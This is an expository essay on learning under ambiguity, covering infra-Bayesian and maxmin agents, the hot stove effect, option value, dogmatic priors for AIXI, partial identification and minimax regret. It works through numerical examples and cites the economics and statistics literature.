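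A Bayesian agent escapes the problem in this case. With a single prior that makes every share equally likely, its estimate of the share falls to about 8% after the ten negative results, and with almost any reasonable prior the estimate approaches the true share as the tests accumulate. This happens because the test results depend on how many people are ill. If 30.4% of a large population tests positive on this test, about 30% must be ill. The agent gets no such signal from the levers or the hopeless spam filter.

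Piatti and colleagues suggest excluding priors that are too close to certainty, and report that this made learning possible in preliminary experiments. They acknowledge that they have no principle for deciding where to set the limit. They also note that people have successfully applied the standard model by treating imperfect observations as perfect, but do not explain why this worked.

An infra-Bayesian agent can also avoid this problem by giving separate weights to separate laws and choosing a whole policy in advance. Suppose that treating a patient is worth 0.6 whether or not the patient is ill, while leaving a patient untreated is worth 1 if the patient is healthy and 0 otherwise. Under a law that allows any share of people to be ill, the best guarantee is 0.6, and an agent with only this law can treat everyone forever. Suppose the agent also has a second law, under which at most 10%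 are ill. It could treat and test the first thousand patients, then stop treating only if fewer than 20% test positive. Under the first law this policy still guarantees almost exactly 0.6, since so few positive results are extremely unlikely if more than 40% are ill. Under the second it earns at least about 0.9 a patient once the testing is over. A long-lived agent will therefore prefer this policy even if the second law has a very small prior weight. Extra laws can't help the agent with the two levers in this way, because it has no test whose result depends on which lever gives the reward.

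## Caution that prevents its own correction

Unlike the agent with the two levers, which has no test it could run, some agents have a test and choose not to run it. The agent that always took a sure 0.5 from machine A could have learned from a few pulls that machine B pays 0.7. Sometimes an agent can learn without risk by waiting, as when a farmer puts off planting until the forecast comes out.

Kosoy's word "unknowable" fits the levers but not machine B, which the agent could understand quite quickly if it were less cautious. When caution keeps an agent away from the evidence that would reduce that caution, the agent stays cautious.

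### Bad reputations that last

Even agents that never think about worst cases can hold a pessimistic belief that stops them from learning it is wrong. Suppose a new restaurant serves meals worth 1 half the time and 0 the other half, while the old place always serves a meal worth 0.4. A hundred diners each try the new restaurant twice, and each becomes a regular there unless both meals were bad. About 75 become regulars and eventually learn that its meals are worth 0.5 on average. The other 25 believe its meals are worth 0, so they go back to the old place and never return. The average estimate among the hundred is 0.375, which is below the old restaurant's 0.4, although the new restaurant is better on average.

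Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the hot stove effect. They show that any process that repeats what has worked is biased against options that at first look worse than they are, and especially against risky and new ones. The diners behave this way without fearing risk or disliking change, which are the explanations people often give for such behaviour.

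The effect can occur even when a learner doesn't avoid an option completely. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell (2020) considers an option whose payoffs average zero, with a standard deviation of 1. A learner samples it twice, then ten more times if the first two results averaged above zero, but only once more if they didn't. The learner's final estimate is −0.14 on average, and about 59% of learners end up with a negative one. Estimates skew negative because ten more samples shrink a first impression of +1 to about 0.17 on average, while one more sample shrinks a first impression of −1 only to about −0.67.

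Bayesian learners take into account the size of their samples, so their beliefs are right on average across many learners. But if they sample more after good news, more than half of them still end up believing the option is worse than they initially expected.

Denrell and March found that slower, less precise or more forgetful learning reduces the bias. A diner who forgets two bad meals will give the restaurant another chance, but will also return to restaurants that really are bad.

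### Habits that experience never upsets

A maxmin agent can avoid an option just because it doesn't know how the option will turn out, even if it has never had a bad experience with it. Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues (2015) show the long-run effect of this in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium and Model Uncertainty*. In a version of their main example, with payoffs in dollars, a player can take a sure $1.25 or play one of two guessing games against a stranger from a large population. In both games, the player and the stranger each choose heads or tails. The low-stakes game pays the player $2 if the choices match and $1 if they don't, and the high-stakes game pays $4 or nothing. Half the strangers choose heads in each game, so the low-stakes game pays $1.50 on average and the high-stakes game pays $2.

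A player who has a single probability for heads always values the high-stakes game at $2 or more, because at least one of the two calls must have a chance of one half or better. This player switches to it after learning that the low-stakes game is worth $1.50. A maxmin player who has played the low-stakes game for years also knows its value, but has no data on the high-stakes game. Whichever call the player makes there, the strangers might all choose the opposite, so the worst case is nothing and the player keeps playing the low-stakes game. A maxmin player who has always taken the $1.25 knows nothing about either game. The worst case is $1 in the low-stakes game and nothing in the high-stakes game, so this player never tries either one.

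A habit is self-confirming if it is the best choice under beliefs that its results never contradict. Battigalli and colleagues prove that when players become more averse to ambiguity, every self-confirming habit remains self-confirming, and others may become so. Players learn from long experience what a habit is worth on average, so greater aversion to ambiguity does not change its value to them. It can only lower the value of the alternatives they have not tried.

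The proof assumes that players see their own payoffs. If they don't, the payoff from even a habitual choice stays ambiguous, and a maxmin player in the example would accept only the sure $1.25. The result also requires that what players see depends on what they do. If they could see what strangers chose in both games, whichever game they played themselves, they would learn the value of every option, and their attitude to ambiguity would make no difference.

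A player who can commit to calling heads or tails by a coin toss wins $2 on average in the high-stakes game, whatever the strangers do. Infra-Bayesian agents can also toss coins, so they wouldn't avoid the high-stakes game in this example. Battigalli and colleagues show that if players can randomise in this way and see their payoffs, ambiguity aversion adds no self-confirming habits.

This offers limited reassurance, because it means only that whenever a maxmin agent gets stuck in a habit, some Bayesian would get stuck there too. With machines A and B, a Bayesian convinced that B pays less than 0.5 would do so. A Bayesian who expected 0.6 from B would try it and keep playing it, while the maxmin agent stayed with A. Randomising between two options helps when each does well where the other does badly, but no available option offsets B in this way.

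### Looking ahead doesn't cure it

An agent that cares about its future might explore in order to learn. Battigalli, Francetich and colleagues (2017), in *Learning and Self-confirming Long-Run Biases*, study such agents betting on draws from an urn. One third of the balls are black and the rest are yellow or green. Yellow may make up two thirds of the balls, one third or none. In each round the agent bets on black or yellow, wins 1 if that colour is drawn, and sees only whether it won.

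Betting on black wins a third of the time, and the agent learns nothing from it. The agent can instead bet on yellow once, stay with yellow if it wins, and otherwise return to black for good. In later rounds this plan wins five times out of nine if yellow is common and one time in three if it isn't, so it never does worse than black after the first round. A Bayesian who considers the three mixtures equally likely tries yellow, because its average chance of winning the first round is one third, the same as black's.

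A maxmin agent considers the worst case, in which there are no yellow balls. The first bet is then sure to lose and the experiment never earns anything back, so the agent bets on black forever, however patient it is. Battigalli and colleagues call such safe, familiar actions "certainty traps", although they do no irreversible harm because the agent could leave at any time. Battigalli and colleagues argue that this conflict between caution and learning is general, because an agent can learn about an action's payoffs only if its hypotheses predict different payoffs for that action, and an ambiguity-averse agent avoids such actions.

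An agent may fail to use information even when it is free. In another of their examples, yellow makes up either 5/12 or 3/12 of the balls, and the agent can bet on black while watching which colour comes up. An agent with strong but not extreme ambiguity aversion initially plans to bet on yellow in the second round if it sees yellow in the first. After seeing yellow, it values the yellow bet at 0.321 and the black one at 0.333, so it abandons the plan even though yellow's probability has just risen to 0.354. An agent that chooses its whole policy in advance and keeps to it, as infra-Bayesian agents do, avoids this reversal.

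In the original urn problem, a second law can lead an infra-Bayesian agent to experiment, as it did with the imperfect disease test. If the second law fixes yellow at two thirds, the experiment gains about 0.22 points in every later round under that law, and loses a third of a point once under the law that leaves all three mixtures open. With γ at 0.999, the agent will experiment if the second law has a weight above about 0.15%.

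An agent without that law keeps betting on black, and an agent whose life is too short to make up for any loss from the experiment may do the same. Where a trial could do permanent harm, as with the machine that may break, even a long-lived agent needs another source of evidence, such as a mentor.

### What waiting is worth

Trying yellow means betting on an option that the agent distrusts. Waiting for news can be safer, and it can be the right choice even for someone who has no aversion to ambiguity. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, made this point about developing natural areas, and Claude Henry independently reached a similar conclusion that year. Flooding a valley can't be undone, so if people expect to learn what the valley is worth, preserving it for now and keeping the choice open has a value of its own. Economists call this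 option value or quasi-option value. The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It requires uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn.

Suppose an irreversible project earns $10 million if conditions are good and loses $8 million if they are bad. Never building earns nothing, and waiting a year costs $1 million. The Bayesian puts the probability of good conditions at 0.6, while the maxmin agent knows only that it lies between 0.4 and 0.8.

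| Value in millions of dollars | Build now | Wait, learn the conditions, build if good | Wait, learn nothing, build anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, probability 0.6 | 2.8 | 5 | 1.8 |
| Maxmin agent, worst case of 0.4 to 0.8 | −0.8 | 3 | −1.8 |

If the year will reveal the conditions, both agents wait. For the Bayesian, the information raises the value of waiting from 1.8 to 5, because it removes a 40% chance of losing 8. An agent using any single probability between 0.1 and 0.875 would also wait, so the maxmin agent isn't unusually careful here.

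If the year will reveal nothing, the Bayesian builds at once, while the maxmin agent never builds, because its position is the same a year later. Option value justifies a delay only if information will come, so it does not justify this refusal, even though the refusal can look like prudent waiting. A planner who postpones a project until there is more evidence should therefore be able to say what evidence they expect and roughly when it will arrive.

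If a survey gives the right answer with probability *q*, whatever the conditions, the Bayesian prefers to wait for it when *q* is above about 0.76. The more cautious maxmin agent will wait for a less accurate survey, with *q* above about 0.66, because the alternative it would give up is worth 0 to it, while the Bayesian's is worth 2.8. But if the maxmin agent's range began at 0, it wouldn't pay the $1 million even for a perfect survey, because in the worst case the project is certain to be bad and the survey only confirms this.

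Arrow and Fisher assumed that news arrives whether or not anyone develops the land. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, calls this "independent learning". If only building reveals the conditions, the owners learn nothing by waiting, and building a small part first may be the best way to learn. Suppose they can build a tenth of the project now, at a tenth of the gain or loss, and decide on the rest a year later, with the same $1 million cost of delay. This pilot is worth 4.68 to the Bayesian and 2.52 to the maxmin agent, so both prefer it to building everything now or building nothing.

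The prospect of news is not always a reason to hold back, either. In 1980 Larry Epstein gave general conditions for when it is. They depend on how the benefit of committing a little more now varies with what the decision-maker might believe after the news. If that benefit is a concave function of those beliefs, more informative news lowers its average, which is a reason to commit less now. A convex function has the opposite effect, and if the function is neither concave nor convex, the effect can go in either direction.

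The project is an example of the concave case if we ignore the cost of waiting. Once the probability of good conditions is *p*, having built is worth 18*p* − 8. Having waited is worth the same if 18*p* − 8 is positive, and 0 if it is negative. Having built is therefore as good as having waited when *p* is above 4/9, and increasingly worse as *p* falls below 4/9.

For the convex case, suppose a town can spend 1 now on a road it needs to open a mine next year. The mine earns 10 or loses 12 with equal probability. If the town won't learn which before deciding whether to open the mine, it won't open it, and the road is a waste. If it will learn first, the road is worth 5 on average and the town should build it. Expecting to learn more is then a reason to make an irreversible investment now. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, adds that some standard conclusions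 need to change when people can develop land by degrees instead of all or nothing.

### Two reasons for a firm to wait

Economists have combined option value with maxmin in the theory of investment. In *Irreversible Investment and Knightian Uncertainty* (Nishimura and Ozaki, 2002), a firm owns a patent but must build a factory to use it, and the factory has no other use. The following numbers fit the paper's two-period example. The factory costs 10, and the interest rate is zero. If the firm builds now, the factory earns 4 this year, then 16 next year in a boom or 4 in a slump. The firm can also wait and build only if there is a boom.

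| Next year | Build now | Wait | Value of the patent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even chance of 16 or 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| More risk: even chance of 20 or 0 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| More ambiguity: 16 or 4, chance of boom from 0.3 to 0.7 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

Both changes make the firm wait, but for different reasons. More risk makes waiting better, because the firm gains from a bigger boom and avoids a deeper slump by not building. More ambiguity makes both options worse, but it hurts building now more, because building exposes the firm to the whole gap of 12 between boom and slump, while waiting puts only the profit of 6 at stake. Risk therefore raises the value of the patent from 4 to 5, and ambiguity cuts it to 1.8.

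Nishimura and Ozaki prove that the same contrast holds when profits change continuously. The firm knows how much profits fluctuate but not their average growth rate, so it plans for the lowest rate it considers possible. If it discounts the future at 5% a year, a factory that earns 1 a year is worth 50 with profits growing at 3% and 25 with profits growing at 1%. In this model, the range of growth rates the firm considers possible never narrows, however long it watches. But the firm still sees its potential profits rise and fall, and it builds once they are high enough to justify the factory at the lowest growth rate, so its caution can end without its ever learning the actual rate. In a more general setting, Ferrari, Li and Riedel (2022), in *A Knightian irreversible investment problem*, also use the worst-case scenario to construct the best plan.

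### When waiting is the irreversible act

All of this assumes that the opportunity will still be there. Suppose a rival may take the site while the owners of the $10 million project wait to learn the conditions. The Bayesian should build now if the chance of losing the site is above about 37%. The maxmin agent waits if that chance is below 75% and gives up the project if it is higher. Giving up guarantees the agent 0, but anyone who would have benefited from the project loses it for good.

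Delay can also do direct harm. A tumour spreads while a patient waits for a better treatment, and a species may die out while a government studies whether to protect it. Nor does waiting necessarily keep more choices open than acting. In climate policy, both are hard to reverse, because money spent on new power plants is hard to recover and carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries.

Maxmin doesn't always favour waiting in such cases. Suppose a town can build a sea wall now for 3, or study the coast for a year and then build an equally good one for 2. A flood before then would cost 10 and leave nothing worth protecting. A Bayesian who puts the chance of a flood this year at 5% expects to lose 2.4 by waiting, so waits. A maxmin agent that allows for any chance up to 30% faces a worst-case expected loss of 4.4 from waiting, so builds at once. It builds only because its law covers what may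 happen during the year. If designers describe the dangers of building in detail but treat the present state of affairs as safe, the agent will leave the flood out of its worst case for waiting, and will wait even if a flood is coming.

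## Hypotheses that no evidence can move

Designers can also make an agent hold back forever by giving slightly too much weight to one hypothesis. Suppose an agent can take a safe option that pays 0.85 a round, or an action it has never tried. Under a ruin law with prior weight *e*, trying the action once ruins everything, and the agent gets 0 from then on. Under a prize law with the remaining weight, 1 − *e*, the action pays 1 a round forever. Trying the action is therefore worth

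*e* × 0 + (1 − *e*) × 1 = 1 − *e*

and the agent abstains if *e* is above 0.15.

An agent with *e* = 0.14 values the action at 0.86 and tries it in the first round. An agent with *e* = 0.16 values it at 0.84 and takes the safe option. That option pays 0.85 under both laws, so the second agent gets no evidence about which law is true, and after a million rounds its *e* is still 0.16 and it still abstains. Only trying the action could show which agent has the better prior. If the prize law is true, the first agent earns 0.15 more in every round because of a difference of 0.02 between two numbers that their designers may have guessed. If the ruin law is true, the second agent does better.

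A longer life doesn't help when the ruin is permanent, because the agent avoids the action whenever *e* is above 0.15, whatever the value of γ. If the ruin lasted only one round, an agent with γ = 0.999 would try the action unless *e* was above 0.994, and one with γ = 0.99999 would try it unless *e* was above 0.9999. Almost any prior is therefore good enough for a long-lived agent that can repair its mistakes.

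Neither law leaves Murphy any choice, so a Bayesian with the same prior weights would behave the same way. This kind of pessimism comes entirely from the prior, not from maxmin.

### Fear of hell

A prior can stop an agent from trying almost all of its available actions. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved this for AIXI, an idealised agent that gives simple hypotheses more weight. A hypothesis counts as simple if a short program can produce it, and the program's length depends on which universal Turing machine (an idealised general-purpose computer) runs it. For pure prediction, the choice of machine matters little because it changes the number of errors by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter showed that no such guarantee holds for AIXI's actions.

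Their proof starts with any policy that a computer can carry out, such as "do nothing". They construct an environment that behaves just as AIXI would ordinarily expect while it follows the policy, but sends it to hell the first time it deviates. Then they choose a machine on which this environment outweighs AIXI's ordinary expectations by 1 to a small ε. Deviating earns AIXI nothing if the threat is real and at most 1 otherwise, so it is worth at most ε/(1 + ε). Obeying earns whatever AIXI ordinarily expected from the policy, so it obeys as long as it expects more than ε. When ε is 0.05, AIXI gives the threat a probability of about 95%, and deviating is worth less than 0.048.

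Obeying never weakens the threat, because an obedient agent sees the same things whether the threat is real or not. Leike and Hutter call a prior built around such a threat dogmatic. In their example, an agent earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. With a suitable dogmatic prior, AIXI keeps to a policy that gets only a third of the bits right, though random guessing would get half. In a bandit problem, it can stay forever on any arm that pays more than nothing on average. It learns what its own policy earns, but not what it could earn by doing something else.

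The threat fails against an agent that cares only about its next reward. It also fails if every environment the agent considers is fully observable and always lets it return to any state, provided that the agent looks further ahead as it ages. In that case, the best policy under the prior eventually does as well as possible, whatever weights the designers chose. So the result depends on traps, as the example with the ruin law does.

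The theorem shows that terrible priors exist, but not that a sensible designer would choose one. Leike and Hutter consider the machines in their proofs unnatural, but it is hard to state a rule that excludes them. One could require that the chosen machine and some ordinary reference machine can each imitate the other with a short program. With ε at 0.05, the dogmatic machine needs only 5 extra bits to imitate the ordinary one. For the ordinary machine to imitate the dogmatic one, the program has to describe the policy, and a policy like "do nothing" has a short description. The rule would therefore do little to exclude simple dogmas, and somebody would still have to pick the reference machine.

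An infra-Bayesian agent can behave dogmatically without any hypothesis about hell. Suppose its only law describes what happens while it follows a certain policy and allows anything to happen after it deviates. Murphy then makes the reward 0 forever after any deviation. Forgetting to describe the alternatives would therefore produce the same obedience as deliberately threatening the agent.

### Averaging or assuming the worst

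The forgetful designer's mistake was to let Murphy choose among the alternatives. As with the machine that may break, designers can change an infra-Bayesian agent's choice by splitting one law into many. Suppose they know only that the untried action either ruins everything or gives a reward of 1 forever, and that the chance of ruin lies in a certain range. They can write a separate law for each possible chance of ruin and weight the laws equally, or they can put the whole range inside one law.

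| Possible chance of ruin | Value with separate laws | Value with one law |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The two descriptions lead to different choices only in the top row if the safe option yields 0.85, only in the middle row if it yields 0.6, and only in the bottom row if it yields 0.4. An agent with one law for the whole range from 0 to 1 would turn down the action even if the safe option yielded 0.01, while an agent with separate laws turns it down only when the safe option yields more than 0.5.

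The separate laws look more reasonable here, but their values depend on the equal weights. If the designers gave more weight to the low chances of ruin, the value in the bottom row could be 0.7 or 0.9, and an agent that took the safe option could not discover that the weights were badly chosen.

### Tests that take too long, and tests that don't exist

An agent can be unable to test a hypothesis even if no single action does lasting harm. One example is the hot-stove critic's law, which predicts gold after half a lifetime of burns. Suppose the reward per round is 0.5 for leaving the stove alone, 0 for a burn and 1 for gold. The agent needs 500 burns to test the law if γ = 0.999, and 50,000 if γ = 0.99999. In both cases the burns take up about 39% of the total weight the agent gives to its future.

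The full test is then worth about 0.61 if the law is true and 0.30 if it is false, so the agent should run it only if the law's weight is above roughly 0.65. This threshold is almost the same for every γ close to 1. The agent can't learn anything from a shorter test, because an ordinary stove would produce the same first 499 burns. If the gold came after a fixed 10,000 burns, a weight of about 1% would be enough at γ = 0.999999, and a smaller weight would be enough for an agent with an even longer life.

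Excluding laws that depend on γ preserves the theorems but doesn't protect a real agent, which has only one γ. If that γ is 0.99999, a law under which gold appears after exactly 50,000 burns is still allowed, and testing it would lose the agent just as much reward.

Kosoy's clone laws are an example in which no test is possible. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, she considers agents that run the same program but have different roles in a game. Suppose two clones each find out at the start whether they are a buyer or a seller, and keep that role for life. They can make a deal that gives the buyer 0.9 and the seller 0.3, or one that gives each of them 0.5. Both follow the same policy, so in effect they choose it before either knows its role. If the prior probability of being the buyer is *q*, the first deal is worth 0.3 + 0.6*q*, and the clones choose it if *q* is above one third.

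Neither clone can infer *q* from its observations, since it only sees which role it got. Kosoy concludes that two clone laws that differ only in their role probabilities typically can't belong to the same learnable class, and that the prior has to settle these probabilities. She describes the result as a "notion of fairness", because *q* determines how much each role's interests count. The lack of evidence is therefore less worrying here than for the ruin law, which makes a factual claim about whether an action ruins everything. Nobody expects to learn by experiment how much a buyer's interests should count against a seller's.

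### The same problem in statistics

Data can't settle some factual questions, even when collecting it is harmless. Suppose a scale shows the combined weight of a parcel and its box, and the box weighs between 0 and 4 kg. If a million weighings show that the total is 10 kg, the parcel weighs between 6 and 10 kg, and every weight in this range fits the readings equally well. Statisticians call such a range the identified set.

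Suppose a box and the parcel inside it are only ever weighed together, and the total is about 10 kg. A statistician who first believed that the box weighs about 1 kg will conclude that the parcel weighs about 9 kg. A colleague who believed that the box weighs about 3 kg will say 7 kg, and more weighings won't bring their estimates closer. Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, notes that a Bayesian can always analyse a model like this by supplying a full prior, but that there is "no Bayesian free lunch", because for some quantities the final belief is identical to the prior.

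The Bayesian answer can also look more precise than it is. If the statistician considers every box weight equally likely, a 90% interval for the parcel runs from 6.2 to 9.8 kg. But if the box weighs 0.1 kg, the parcel weighs 9.9 kg, and the interval misses this however often the statistician repeats the weighing. By the classical standard, a 90% interval should contain the true value in 90% of repetitions, whatever that value is. According to *Semiparametric Bayesian Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2022), Moon and Schorfheide showed in 2012 that Bayesian intervals are generally too small by this standard when the data fix a quantity only to a range.

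Giacomini and Kitagawa (2021), in *Robust Bayesian Inference for Set-Identified Models*, solve this by splitting the prior in two. They keep a single prior for what the data can revise, which here is the total weight. For what the data can't revise, they use every prior consistent with the known restrictions. In the parcel example, their method gives a range of 6 to 10 kg for the expected weight, and the two statisticians now agree.

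Their method also shows how much of an ordinary Bayesian result comes from the data. *Fast Posterior Sampling in Tightly Identified SVARs Using 'Soft' Sign Restrictions* (2026) applies it to a model of the oil market. The robust intervals for the effects of a sudden change in oil supply are similar to the ordinary ones, so the unrevisable part of the prior hardly matters there. The paper reports that this part of the prior supplies much of the apparent information in some other applications. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) uses the same class of priors to choose policies, because an ordinary Bayesian choice would depend on the unrevisable part no matter how much data there was.

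*Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis* (Florens and Simoni, 2021) shows that data can inform a quantity they don't measure directly if the prior links it to something they do measure. If the statistician believes that a box weighs a tenth as much as its contents, a total of 11 kg implies that the contents weigh 10 kg. An agent that believes the untried action resembles a safer one can revise *e* in the same way. But the weighings don't test the assumed ratio, and conclusions reached this way are only as reliable as the link they rely on.

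Giacomini and Kitagawa divide the prior much as infra-Bayesianism does, averaging over one part and keeping a range for the other. Lim (2026), in *Partially Identified Ambiguity*, studies when such a division is consistent. In Lim's example, a study tests whether a policy's effect on the people studied is −2 or +2, which are equally likely beforehand. The effect on the people the policy is meant for may be up to 1 higher or lower. If the study is right 90% of the time and its result is favourable, the policy's expected effect on them lies between 0.6 and 2.6. If the study is always right, the range is 1 to 3. A favourable result from a more accurate study moves the range up, but it stays 2 wide because the evidence changes only the weights on −2 and +2. Putting a prior over the priors in the set doesn't help, since they all predict the same data, so the evidence leaves their relative weights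 unchanged.

Lim then adds the belief that the policy's effect on its intended recipients is zero on average. Before the study, approving the policy regardless of the result has a worst case of 0. If the decision-maker recalculates the worst case after seeing the result, it is an effect of size only 1 after good news and of size 3 after bad news. These worst cases average −0.8, so a decision-maker who was willing to approve the policy beforehand knows that the study will, on average, make approval look worse. Lim proves that this inconsistency never arises if there is a single prior over everything the data can distinguish and the ambiguity within each identified set is independent of the others. It can arise if the ambiguity has any other form.

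An infra-Bayesian agent avoids the problem anyway, by choosing its whole policy in advance. Still, Lim's result suggests a sensible rule for designers: average over the hypotheses that evidence can tell apart, and assume the worst about the rest. This rule doesn't settle the case of the untried action, because the evidence there depends on what the agent does, whereas Lim's decision-maker gets the study's result whatever they decide. If the agent takes the safe option, it can't tell the ruin and prize laws apart, so under the rule both possibilities would go inside one law and the action's value would be 0. If it tries the action, it can tell them apart, so the two laws would stay separate and the action's value would be 1 − *e*.

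### Sets that never shrink

A set of priors can also be so broad that even excellent evidence has no effect on it. Statisticians call this inertia, and it is why the agent learned nothing from the imperfect disease test. For any run of results, the set contained a prior extreme enough to withstand it.

Piatti and colleagues had no principle for deciding which extreme priors to exclude, but the exact limit may matter little in practice. Suppose a coin lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time. If the agent's lowest prior probability that the coin favours heads is one in a million, nine heads in a row raise it above 99%. If the lowest is one in a trillion, fifteen heads do the same. *Bayesian learning with multiple priors and non-vanishing ambiguity* offers another remedy, which is to update only the priors that pass a test of plausibility against the data. A prior that put nearly all its probability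 on the coin favouring tails would fail after ten heads in a row, because such a run is almost impossible under that prior.

Neither remedy works for the ruin law. Suppose the agent's range for *e* runs from 0.05 to 0.3. A safe round is equally likely under both laws, so it leaves the odds unchanged, and the range is the same after a million rounds. The plausibility test doesn't remove any priors, since all of them gave the safe rounds the same probability.

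### Whether pessimism removes the arbitrary choice

The parcel example best supports the claim that pessimism can remove an arbitrary prior. The two statisticians had no evidence for their opinions about the box, and Giacomini and Kitagawa's method makes those opinions irrelevant. A drone that can lift 10 kg can carry the parcel, whichever of them is right. Kosoy defends laws on similar grounds in AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022). Asked what an agent would lose by averaging over its credal set, Kosoy answers that any average leads back to the Bayesian setting, where guarantees hold only for environments that match something in the prior. A guarantee based on a law holds in every environment that obeys the law, including ones the designers never imagined.

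But someone also had to supply the 4 kg limit on the box. Giacomini, Kitagawa and Uhlig (2019), in *Estimation under Ambiguity*, argue that a single prior and the set of all possible priors can both be poor descriptions of what a researcher knows. They propose an intermediate set that can also reflect the researcher's probabilistic beliefs. In a later version of the paper, this set consists of priors close to a benchmark prior, so the researcher has to choose the benchmark and how close to it the other priors must be.

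The untried action makes this objection stronger. If the law allows any chance of ruin, the agent never tries the action, however small the safe option's reward. Designers who find that absurd can cap the chance of ruin. The agent then tries the action if the cap is 0.14 but never does if it is 0.16. This is the original threshold again, and the agent has no more evidence about the cap than it had about *e*.

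The designers have to declare some option safe. If they ruled nothing out, even the safe option would have a worst case of 0, and the agent would have no reason to prefer one action to another. Once they declare an option safe, the agent sticks to it, much as AIXI sticks to the policy in a dogmatic prior.

Pessimism therefore removes the arbitrariness when the limits of the set have independent support. The 4 kg limit could come from measuring the boxes on sale, and a cap on the chance of ruin could come from records of similar machines. The set then has an advantage over a prior, because a limit is easier to justify than a complete list of weights. People who believe that the chance of ruin is 0.02, 0.05 or 0.1 can all accept a cap of 0.14, even though they disagree on the exact chance.

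Unless the set has independent support, pessimism only moves the arbitrary choice from the prior to the set. Designers who pick a cap of 0.14 or 0.16 without a basis for either are deciding whether the agent will try the action, and it would be more honest to make that decision directly.

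## When unlimited data leave a range: minimax regret in place of maxmin

A cap on the chance of ruin needs evidence, and ordinary records can often supply such limits without anybody's opinion about probabilities. Suppose a hospital has given a new treatment to 40% of its patients, and it worked for three quarters of them. The hospital wants to know how often the treatment would work if every patient got it. The observed successes make up 30% of all patients. The other 60% of patients got the old treatment, so nobody knows how they would have responded to the new one. If it would have failed for all of them, its overall success rate is 0.3, and if it would have cured them all, the rate is 0.9.

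As with the parcel and its box, even unlimited records of this kind would leave a range. Economists call this partial identification. Minimax regret is an alternative to maxmin for choosing in that situation without a prior. It ranks options by how far each might fall short of the best one, and it is often much less cautious.

### Bounds from missing outcomes

Let *q* be the share of patients who got a treatment and *m* its success rate among them. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, derives these limits:

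*q* × *m* ≤ success rate if everyone gets the treatment ≤ *q* × *m* + (1 − *q*)

The range is as wide as the share of patients who didn't get the treatment. Doubling the number of patients gives better estimates of *q* and *m*, but the range stays 0.6 wide as long as doctors treat the same share. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, Dominitz and Manski (2025) stress that only a different kind of data or an added assumption can narrow such a range. A more capable learner with the same records and assumptions gets the same range.

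If the old treatment worked for half of the 60% who got it, its success rate for everyone also has a range, from 0.3 to 0.7. The new treatment's advantage could then be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.6. With two treatments and records like these, that range is always 1 wide and includes zero, so we can never tell from the records alone which treatment is better.

The hospital could assume that the missing outcomes resemble the observed ones, which would put the new treatment's success rate at 0.75. This is reasonable if doctors assigned the treatments at random, but not if they gave the new one to the patients they expected to benefit. Weaker assumptions narrow the range but don't reduce it to a single number. In one of Manski's examples, the records of three clinicians put their patients' chance of survival at 0.4 to 0.7, 0.2 to 0.6 and 0.5 to 1. If the chance is the same for all three groups,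 it is between 0.5 and 0.6. The lower limit comes from the widest range, so even poor records can be useful. Manski warns that stronger assumptions generally give more precise conclusions that deserve less belief.

Even a perfect randomised trial can't show exactly how many patients a treatment kills who would have lived without it, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without treatment. If 30% of patients die with the treatment and 40% die without it, the treatment saves lives on balance, but the share of all patients it kills who would otherwise have lived could be anything from 0 to 30%. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, explain that this range matters to someone who considers a death caused by treatment worse than a death from withholding it. Someone who counts the two deaths equally needs only the averages from the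 trial.

### Keeping the largest shortfall small

Suppose the hospital knows that the old treatment works half the time, from earlier years when everyone got it. The new treatment works at some rate between 0.3 and 0.9, and the hospital must set a policy for its future patients.

A maxmin planner compares the old treatment's 0.5 with the new treatment's worst case, 0.3, and keeps the old treatment. The regret of a policy is its shortfall from the policy that would have been best, given how well the new treatment works. (Kosoy's regret relative to a law compares worst cases instead.) If the new treatment works at 0.9, the maxmin planner's regret is 0.4. Giving everyone the new treatment has a regret of at most 0.2, which occurs if it works at 0.3.

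Minimax regret picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest. If the hospital can give different patients different treatments, it does best to split them. Let *a* be the old treatment's success rate, *L* and *U* the limits for the new one, and *d* the share of patients who get the new one. If the new treatment is as good as possible, the patients who missed it create a regret of (1 − *d*)(*U* − *a*). If it is as bad as possible, the patients who got it create a regret of *d*(*a* − *L*). Raising *d* lowers the first figure and raises the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal:

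(1 − *d*)(*U* − *a*) = *d*(*a* − *L*), which gives *d* = (*U* − *a*)/(*U* − *L*)

Here *d* is 0.4/0.6, or two thirds, and the largest regret is about 0.133. The formula applies when *a* lies between the limits. Otherwise one treatment is at least as good as the other throughout the range, and everyone should get that treatment.

| Policy | Success rate if the new treatment works at 0.3 | Success rate if it works at 0.9 | Largest regret |
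|---|---|---|---|
| Old treatment for everyone | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| New treatment for everyone | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| New treatment for two thirds | 0.367 | 0.767 | 0.133 |

With the split, the planner gives up maxmin's guarantee, since the success rate may fall to 0.367, but takes account of how good the new treatment might be. Maxmin ignores the upper limit on the new treatment's success rate, so it keeps the old treatment whether that limit is 0.51 or 1. Minimax regret gives the new treatment to about 5% of patients when the limit is 0.51 and 71% when it is 1.

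A Bayesian planner who considers every rate from 0.3 to 0.9 equally likely expects the new treatment to have a success rate of 0.6 and gives it to everyone. The split lowers the expected success rate under this prior by 0.033, to 0.567, but reduces the largest regret from 0.2 to 0.133, which is worthwhile for anyone who doubts the prior.

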